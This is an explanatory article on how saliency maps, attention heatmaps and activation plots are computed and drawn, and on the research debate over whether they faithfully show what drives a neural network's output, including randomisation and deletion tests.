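# Do saliency maps and attention heatmaps tell readers accurately what happens inside a model?

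## How saliency maps, attention heatmaps and activation plots are made

Saliency maps, attention heatmaps and activation plots are pictures of numbers that researchers compute from a neural network. The researchers work in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A network has millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can understand a decision just by reading them. Researchers therefore compute a smaller set of numbers, usually one score for each part of the input, and draw the scores as colour over the photograph or text.

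A saliency map scores each part of an input for its importance to one chosen output. An attention heatmap shows the proportions in which a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, mixes information from different positions in its input. An activation plot shows how strongly one internal component responds. The three can look much the same. A red patch over a dog's head may mean that small changes to those pixels would change the network's score for "dog", that one layer passed on much information from there, or only that some neuron was active. Any of these can be true without the others, so a reader needs to know how the picture was made.

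### Saliency maps

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and returns a score $S_c$ for each class $c$ in a fixed list, such as "dog" or "spoon". The class with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, which makes them positive and sum to one. The probability of "dog" therefore also rises when the score for "cat" falls, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores to consider one class at a time.

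Their saliency map plots the input gradient, the derivative of one class score with respect to every number in the photograph $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Close to $I_0$, the score is approximately linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b$, and each entry of $w$ is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel. If the slope at a pixel is 0.3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.003. If the slope is −0.3, the same change lowers the score by about 0.003. The score is most sensitive to the pixels with the steepest slopes, whether positive or negative.

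The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature can saturate the score, so that it has a strong overall effect but a small local derivative. If a score rises with some quantity $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, the slope at $x = 3$ is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would remove the whole score. Several later methods try to estimate this larger effect. Others multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. This product has a clear meaning in a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i x_i$ is what input $i$ adds to the output and $w_i$ is the output's sensitivity to that input. With $w_i = 2$ and $x_i = 0$, the sensitivity is 2 and the contribution is 0. SmoothGrad itself makes many copies of the photograph with random noise added, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. The result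 describes a small neighbourhood of photographs around the original.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the inside of the network instead of from the pixels. Their method needs a convolutional network, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Every filter produces a grid of responses, or channel, written $A^k$ for channel $k$. (The word "unit" covers both a single neuron and a whole channel.) Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to things like object parts and still keep a rough record of position. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, it gives each channel a weight by averaging the gradient over the channel's positions, numbered from $p = 1$ to $Z$:

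$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

It then adds up the channels with those weights and sets every negative total to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where they respond with 4 and 3, the weighted total is 1.4. Where they respond with 0 and 5, the total is −1 and the map shows 0, just as it would over blank sky where neither channel responds. Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately leave out this evidence against the class because they expect such regions to belong to other classes.

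For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and any smooth outline comes from interpolation between cells. The target can also be something other than a class, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about the image.

Some saliency maps don't use gradients. The researcher covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and plots how far the score falls. These occlusion maps take much longer to compute than gradient maps, but each value shows how the score actually changed when a patch was covered.

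### Attention heatmaps

A transformer divides its input into positions. In text these are tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in an image they are square patches. Each position carries a vector, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer, and attention is the step at which positions exchange information. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it, every position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

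$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ compares the query of each position with the key of every other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops these match scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one: match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention heatmap plots these weights, with one row for each receiving position and one column for each source. When researchers write that one word "attends to" another, they mean that the weight in that cell is large.

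An attention heatmap shows the weights but not the value vectors the network multiplies them by. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero passes on almost nothing. The heatmap also leaves out the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the layer's output, so much of a position's content may stay where it is. And because each row of weights must sum to one, some positions receive weight even when none is relevant.

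One input also yields many heatmaps, because each layer runs several attention calculations, known as heads, in parallel. Each head learns its own way of forming queries, keys and values. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 384 separate patterns for a single input to BERT-Large, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads. In one of the heads Vig draws from the language model GPT-2, every word attends to the word before it. In another, the weight spreads almost evenly over the earlier words. Vig interprets heavy weight on the first token of a text as probably a null result, meaning that the head had nothing else to pick out.

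A researcher can show one head or combine them all. The common way to combine them, attention rollout, comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It averages the weights of a layer over its heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

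Each entry of $R$ sums over all the routes from one input position to one position in the last layer. The formula assumes an even split between attention and bypass without measuring how large each one is.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes every step in making such a picture for an image transformer. The network has an extra position, the classification token, whose final vector goes to the classifier, so the method keeps only that token's row of $R$. It arranges the row as a grid of 14 by 14 patches, stretches the grid to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The picture retains 196 numbers for the entire network, while a single layer with 12 heads and 197 positions has about 466,000 attention weights.

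Rollout does not use a class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) contrasts it with Grad-CAM on this point, explaining that rollout estimates what each patch contributes to the classification token regardless of which class scores highest. A photograph of a dog and a cat therefore has only one rollout map, and a highlighted dog is not evidence for "dog" in particular. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, attribute the popularity of attention pictures to an intuitive assumption that the weights indicate how important the inputs are, but the formula does not guarantee this.

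### Activation plots, feature visualizations and top examples

An activation is the number a unit outputs for a given input. A channel in a convolutional network has a grid of activations, one at each position, which a researcher can lay over the input photograph. In a language model, a neuron has one activation per token, and the usual display shades each token's background according to the activation.

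Single neurons make awkward subjects, because many of them respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They plot features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or in other words a particular mixture of neurons. To find such directions they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum:

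$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, the number the plot shows. $W_e$ and the $b$ terms are learned. Training penalises large activations, which leaves most features at zero for any given token. The set that Bricken and colleagues study most closely has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. The sum only approximates $x$, and no feature's plot shows the remainder.

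A plot of $f_i$ shows where the feature is active, but that activity may or may not affect the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues show both the activity and its effect on the same line of text. An orange background marks the feature's activation at each token. Underlines show which tokens became more or less likely when they set the feature to zero and reran the rest of the model, so a token can have a strong background and no underline. Attribution graphs apply a similar idea to many features at once, as diagrams of estimated influences.

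To show what a unit responds to in general, researchers use either real or synthetic inputs. With real inputs, they run the network over a large dataset and display the inputs that activate the unit most, called top-activating examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe showing the top nine images as common practice and identify two problems with it. If an image shows a bird on a branch, the viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The nine images may also all show one kind of thing when the unit responds to several, because the display omits lower-ranked images.

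A feature visualization is a synthetic image that drives the activation $a$ as high as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, shifts the image slightly along that gradient and repeats. Here $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, unrelated to the $R$ in rollout. Without this penalty, the result is usually a high-frequency pattern that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists possible targets, including a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer and a class score, and each target gives a different image from the same network. A penalty supplied by a second network that has learned what photographs look like makes the image more realistic, but it is then hard to tell which parts of the image come from each network.

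### From scores to a picture

To make a gradient saliency map for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog and a cat, a researcher first chooses a target output, such as the raw score for "dog". The map covers only that output, so it does not show what favours "cat". It also does not show whether "dog" was the network's answer, because a researcher can compute a map for any class, including one to which the network gives a very low probability.

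Computing the gradient gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 slopes, some positive and some negative. They don't measure the effects of large changes, or of two regions that matter only in combination.

A heatmap shows one value per pixel, so the researcher has to merge the slopes for the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adds the three magnitudes. For a pixel with slopes (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) and another with (0.3, 0, 0), taking the largest gives both pixels 0.3, while adding gives 0.9 and 0.3. Attention heatmaps require the same kind of merging across heads and layers. Averaging over two heads gives 0.5 whether their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or both 0.5.

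Both rules for merging colours also discard the sign. Smilkov and colleagues explain that this is reasonable for ordinary photographs, where the sign depends on the setting. A dark ball on a bright background has negative slopes, and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black, where a positive slope is evidence for the class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. Neither display has become standard, although *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that the two can highlight noticeably different regions of the same image.

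Next the software rescales the scores to fit a colour scale, usually from 0 to 1. It may divide them by their maximum, or it may first subtract the minimum, a procedure known as min-max normalisation. For an input with three parts the results look like this:

| Scores | Divided by the maximum | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.45, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
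| 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 1, 0.94, 0.89 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The scores in the second row are 45 times those in the first, but the two pictures are identical. Min-max scaling also gives the third row the same picture, although its three parts matter almost equally and its weakest part scores far above anything in the first row. The pictures only show how parts of one image compare with each other. When software rescales a map separately from other maps, the map has a brightest spot even if nothing in the image had much influence.

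Heatmaps drawn on a shared colour scale keep their relative magnitudes. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023), which covers heatmaps for spotting unusual regions in images, offers two ways to colour pictures that split a score into components. A separate scale for each component brings out fine differences within it, while a single scale for all components makes their sizes comparable. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, sets the ends of its scale from example images with and without the concept, so an image lacking the concept can come out dark.

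A few pixels often have far steeper slopes than the rest, and dividing all scores by such an outlier can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. In the example photograph, about 500 of the 50,176 pixels then receive the same full colour, however much their scores differ. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises the same problem for CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and adds that the rescaled values are hard to explain to a client because they are only relative. In practice, researchers combine several operations. The procedure in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, blurs the map with a 4-millimetre filter, scales it to its 99th percentile and then tries a range of cut-offs, removing all values below each one. A cut-off at the 95th percentile removes 19 out of 20 values,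 so a region of moderate importance looks the same as one of no importance.

Colour comes next, and its conventions vary, sometimes within a single figure. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks a high score for the class in some panels, but blue marks evidence for the class in the occlusion maps beside them. In Vig's tool, colour identifies the attention head and line thickness shows the weight. Designers can also use bar charts, contours or binary masks instead of a continuous colour scale. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compares contours and binary masks with heatmaps.

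The last step is to lay the colours over the photograph. If the overlay is transparent, the photograph's colours mix with the map's, so the same score looks different on dark fur than on snow. Some methods multiply the map by the image instead. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a pixel with the value 0 can then never appear in the map, so if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball. Multiplying can also copy sharp edges from the photograph into the map when the gradient has none.

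### What a reader has to know

To read any of these pictures, a person needs four pieces of information that the colours alone do not supply.

1. Which quantity the colours show. A gradient, a gradient times the input, a Grad-CAM total, an attention weight and a feature's activation can all appear as a red patch in the same place.
2. What the picture refers to (its referent). This may be a class, a concept, a feature, a head, a channel or a layer. For attention rollout it is the classification token and not any class.
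3. How the scale works: what the two ends of the colour scale stand for, whether other images share it, and what became of negative, extreme and small scores.
4. Whether the picture makes a causal claim, and of what sort. An occlusion map or an underline from switching off a feature records the effect of an actual change. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small one. Attention weights and activations describe what happened during the computation, and whether the output would have differed without them needs a separate test.

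A short caption can cover all of this, such as this one: "Grad-CAM maps for 'tiger cat' at the last convolutional layer. We set negative values to zero and scaled each map to its own maximum. The maps are gradient-based estimates, which we did not check by altering the image."

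## Four views on whether these pictures inform their readers

Researchers disagree about how much a reader can learn from the picture, even with a caption like that one. Some hold that the pictures inform anyone who understands what they represent. Some critics blame the scores, others the way people read colours, and others what a heatmap leaves out.

### The pictures inform readers who know what they show

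Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, want a visual explanation to separate the chosen class from everything else in the photograph and to be sharp enough to show detail. Grad-CAM meets only the first requirement because its grid is coarse. It can locate a cat, but it doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiply the Grad-CAM map by Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

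They do not present the result as a full account of the model. A fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read, so a usable picture has to be less faithful. Its purpose depends on how good the model is. It should help researchers find the failures of a weak model, and help users judge how far to trust a model that is about as good as a person.

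Selvaraju and colleagues' best case is a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps suggested a cause that the researchers could check and correct, although a list of the network's mistakes might have helped them find the same cause.

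They also asked 54 crowdworkers to compare the reliability of two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favored VGG-16, workers who saw Guided Grad-CAM pictures gave an average score of 1.27. Both networks had given the same answers, so the preference must have come from the pictures. But Guided Backpropagation alone produced a score of 1.00, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later found that its maps hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones. VGG-16 and AlexNet also differ in architecture, and the workers may have been responding more to that difference than to anything the networks had learned.

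Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) defend attention heatmaps in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a response to *Attention is not Explanation* by Jain and Wallace (2019), who had found that very different attention weights often leave a prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted sum to a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. The trained network still computed one particular set, using a component trained together with the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat the heatmap as one of several possible explanations.

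Whether that is enough depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation, which is a reconstruction that makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what the network did. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that research offering plausible explanations survives the criticism. On faithfulness, they concede that attention weights agree poorly with other measures of importance, and they confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is incorrect. They extract the components of the matrix that affect the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that these have a causal role in tasks that depend on context. Their defense applies to the filtered matrix, though, and the usual heatmap shows the raw one.

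### The scores are at fault

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues examine which changes leave a method's output the same. A method cannot help with a task that depends on something the method ignores. Suppose a researcher shuffles the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans and trains a new network on the shuffled data. If the saliency maps stay the same, they never explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

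An edge detector is the extreme case, because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using any trained network, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. The outlines often fall on parts of the image that seem relevant to the class. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird sees the bird's outline and takes it as confirmation.

Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a very small network, which slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $l$ at pixel $x_{ij}$ is

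$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive response and 0 elsewhere. In an even region of the photograph the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

No choice of colours can repair scores of this kind. Information theory has an exact statement of the point, the data-processing inequality. For a given photograph, let $W$ be the network's weights, $S$ the scores and $P$ the picture that software draws from them. Then

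$$I(W;P) \le I(W;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the scores come out the same whatever the network has learned, the right-hand side is zero, and the picture carries no information about the weights either.

Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They offer the tests as guidance, not as a verdict on existing methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recounts an objection by Yona and a co-author that the results depend on the choice of images, and that some of the failing methods pass a redesigned version. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

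Jain and Wallace make the corresponding case against attention heatmaps. People who show these heatmaps tend to assume that the words with high weights are responsible for the prediction. If so, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving them to other words should change the output. Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and found that neither held consistently. In one negative film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave practically the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

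Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem starts before the attention step. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" may already contain information from the entire review, but the heatmap assigns all of that vector's weight to the one word. Attention weights agreed much better with other measures in a simpler network that does not mix information between words beforehand. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so the same concern applies to them, although Jain and Wallace did not test any.

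*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that neither side of this argument has definitive theoretical support. Both rest mainly on experiments, and a recent one favours the critics. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, altered small transformer language models so that function words and punctuation received 16 to 24% more attention. Two of the models predicted no better, one gave mixed results and one may have got worse. However, they confirmed the extra attention only over short distances, and they report the lack of benefit at longer ones.

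### The reading is at fault

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people can misunderstand a saliency map even when its scores are entirely faithful. Readers may assume that a model reasons as they would, and discount a highlighted full stop because it would not matter to them. Their perception of a colour may also depend on the area it covers, and their ratings may drift as they see more examples.

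Readers can misread even a scale on which darker simply means more important, because they already have habits for reading marked text. People highlight passages to memorise them, to summarise a page or to flag a contradiction, and when they see someone else's highlighting they guess at its purpose. They do the same with a saliency map, although nobody chose the highlighted words for any such purpose.

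To study how people read heatmaps separately from what a model computes, Schuff and colleagues coloured sentences with random scores and asked 50 crowdworkers how important particular words had been "to the model". Any pattern in the answers that the colours did not explain had to come from the sentences or the readers. The researchers found several such patterns, including an effect of word length. One worker rated the importance of a red full stop at only 3 out of 7, commenting that there seemed to be no reason for it to matter.

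Colour still had by far the largest effect on the ratings, which is consistent with the defenders' claim that people get the main message. The experiment shows that irrelevant things shift people's judgements. But because it has no correct rating for a given shade, it can't show how often the shift would lead someone to a false conclusion about a model.

### The picture leaves too much out

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what a saliency map is for. A map that highlights a husky's fur is useful to someone who asks why the network answered "husky" and not "shih-tzu", but the fur may be irrelevant to why it answered "dog" and not "cat". A reader with the second question can come away with a false belief even if the scores are right and the colours are clear. Elisha and colleagues therefore want every map to answer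 a stated question that specifies whether the map compares classes and how broad those classes are. They tested this idea by scoring maps against models, without human readers, so it is still a prediction that people would understand such maps better.

Even when a map's question is stated, readers can't tell what the highlighted region contributes. Red over fur might mean that the network uses its colour, its texture or its length. Proponents of concept-based methods want the explanation to name the property. The best-known method is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A researcher collects images of a concept such as stripes, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images, and measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". The result describes the effect of stripes, but the method covers only the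 concepts that the researcher thought to test. Elisha and colleagues see combining saliency maps with such methods as a next step.

Selvaraju and colleagues found the same gap in their tiger cat example and added finer detail to fill it. But that detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on what the network learned, so the stripes in the map may reflect only the stripes in the photograph.

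### What each view predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about what would help readers.

| Change, with everything else held fixed | Who expects it to help most |
|---|---|
| Explain what the colours measure | Selvaraju and colleagues; Wiegreffe and Pinter |
| Replace the scores with ones that track the model better | Adebayo and colleagues; Jain and Wallace |
| Draw the same scores in another way | Schuff and colleagues |
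| State the question, or name the concept | Elisha and colleagues; proponents of concept-based methods |

An experiment with a known correct explanation could distinguish between these views. Suppose a researcher trains a network to answer "dog" whenever a small blue square appears in the corner of a photograph, and confirms that nothing else affects the answer. A perfect map would then highlight only the square. If bad scores are the only problem, people who see this map should name the square as the cause. Schuff and colleagues would expect some people to still get it wrong, perhaps because the square is small or because it seems an absurd reason to say "dog". Elisha and colleagues would expect people to find the square but disagree about whether its colour, shape or position matters. The maps' defenders would be satisfied if people who understand the map judged the network better than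 people who see only the photograph and the answer.

The three criticisms can all be true, because they concern different steps. The scores have to match the model, the reader has to recover them from the colours, and the reader has to know what they refer to. If each step independently succeeds in 80% of cases, all three succeed in only 51%. Perfect scores would raise this to 64%, so improving only the scores may produce a modest gain in an experiment even where bad scores are a serious problem. Some researchers have worked on more than one of these steps. Kim co-wrote both *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and TCAV, and Jacovi and Goldberg, two of Schuff's co-authors, had earlier written about how to define faithfulness.

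Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, propose a method that both sides of the attention debate could accept. Researchers would use attention plots to form hypotheses, then test them by switching off heads and measuring what changes. Testing requires running the model, so someone who sees only the published heatmap has an untested hypothesis.

The real disagreements are about facts that experiments can establish:

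- **Whether the scores track what drives the output.** Selvaraju and colleagues need this to hold well enough to be useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter need it only where a heatmap is meant to be faithful, since a plausible explanation can do without it.
- **Whether readers recover the scores from the colours.** If they do, better drawing has little to add.
- **Whether readers can tell which class, concept or feature the picture is about.** If a short label is enough, ordinary heatmaps can stay. If people still cannot say what in the region matters, they need another kind of explanation.
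- **Whether readers can then predict the model.** A picture with small faults at every earlier step may still improve people's predictions, and a flawless one may add nothing to what they would have guessed from the photograph.

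## Whether the plotted scores track what drives the model's output

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the correct saliency map would look like, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the network and see whether the map changes, or they change the photograph and see whether the output changes as the map suggests. For attention heatmaps, they can also change the plotted weights and see whether the prediction changes.

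### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

The best-known of these tests, the model parameter randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same photograph.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
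4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the first one.

Randomising Inception v3, an image classifier, takes 17 stages. By the end, nothing the network learned is left, so a map that depends on what it learned should look very different. In their other test, data randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

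Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. For a model trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation produced a different map for a handwritten zero, but the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a casual viewer would probably have accepted it.

Gradient times input gave a mixed result, and so did a related method, Integrated Gradients. The latter deals with saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the photograph $x$:

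$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In both methods' maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed, and the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the shapes in the photograph remain visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Someone who sees only the magnitudes could mistake a map of a random network for a map of a trained one.

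Later researchers accepted the principle that a map should depend on the model, but found three problems with the test.

The choice of images can affect whether a trained network's saliency map differs from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Faithful maps of the two networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would respond to. In one task, each image joined a photograph from one group of classes (such as an espresso) to a photograph from another (such as a baboon), and only the first group determined the label. After training, the maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered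 both halves. This held for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps mainly by looking at examples, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. Its failure to do so on ordinary photographs is partly due to the photographs used.

Another problem is how the test measures similarity. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine one of its factors:

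$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and with variances of 0.01 and $C_2 = 0.0009$ the factor is only 0.043. Low similarity counts as good in this test, so a method that draws random dots gets an excellent score. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

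The third problem is the order of randomisation. Binder and colleagues observe that if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomised single layers of ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. Since the network had not changed very much, we shouldn't expect its maps to change much either.

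*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, to reduce noise, and starts randomising from the bottom layer. Compared with the same procedure without averaging, the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the network VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only some of the difference between methods. The second fix randomises every layer and measures the entropy of each map's scores, or how spread out they are, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Entropy should rise when the network becomes random.

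Researchers still use the test, but with more modest aims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as one diagnostic among several and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide an output among its inputs, describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' argument about the lake, "necessary" seems too strong for the version that randomises only the top layers. An unchanged map is still good evidence of a problem if every layer is random and the photograph contains several objects.

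### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion tests check more directly whether the pixels a map scores highest are the ones that most affect the output. In the deletion test, a researcher removes pixels from the photograph in order of their score, starting with the highest, and records the class probability at each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly. In the insertion test, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes following Petsiuk and colleagues, the researcher starts from a blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, which should make the probability rise quickly.

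The usual summary is the area under the curve. Suppose that two maps of the same photograph give these results in a deletion test:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Probability of "dog", map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Map A does better because removing its highest-scored pixels hurts the prediction early on. The result depends only on the order of the pixels. Squaring all of map A's scores would make its colours look very different but leave its area at 0.275, so a good deletion score does not show that a colour twice as strong means twice the effect.

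Binder and colleagues compared methods on a test of this kind, replacing patches of the photograph with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The order was reversed on the randomisation test. A method can therefore find pixels that matter to the output even if it is rather insensitive to the weights, perhaps because the network relies on the main object and the method tends to outline it. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would recommend a different method depending on which test it was.

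Deletion produces images unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on photographs has rarely or never seen a dog with a grey square for a head. When the probability falls, the cause may be the missing head or the added square, and the curve doesn't separate the two. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, give this change in the input distribution as a reason such tests are hard to interpret.

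No way of filling the gap is neutral. Black pixels stand out on snow but not on a black dog. Blur keeps the average colour, so the network may still recognise grass. One variant of the test, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the edges less obvious. Even with a perfect fill, the outline of the removed area may reveal the shape of a dog. Researchers can try several fills and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

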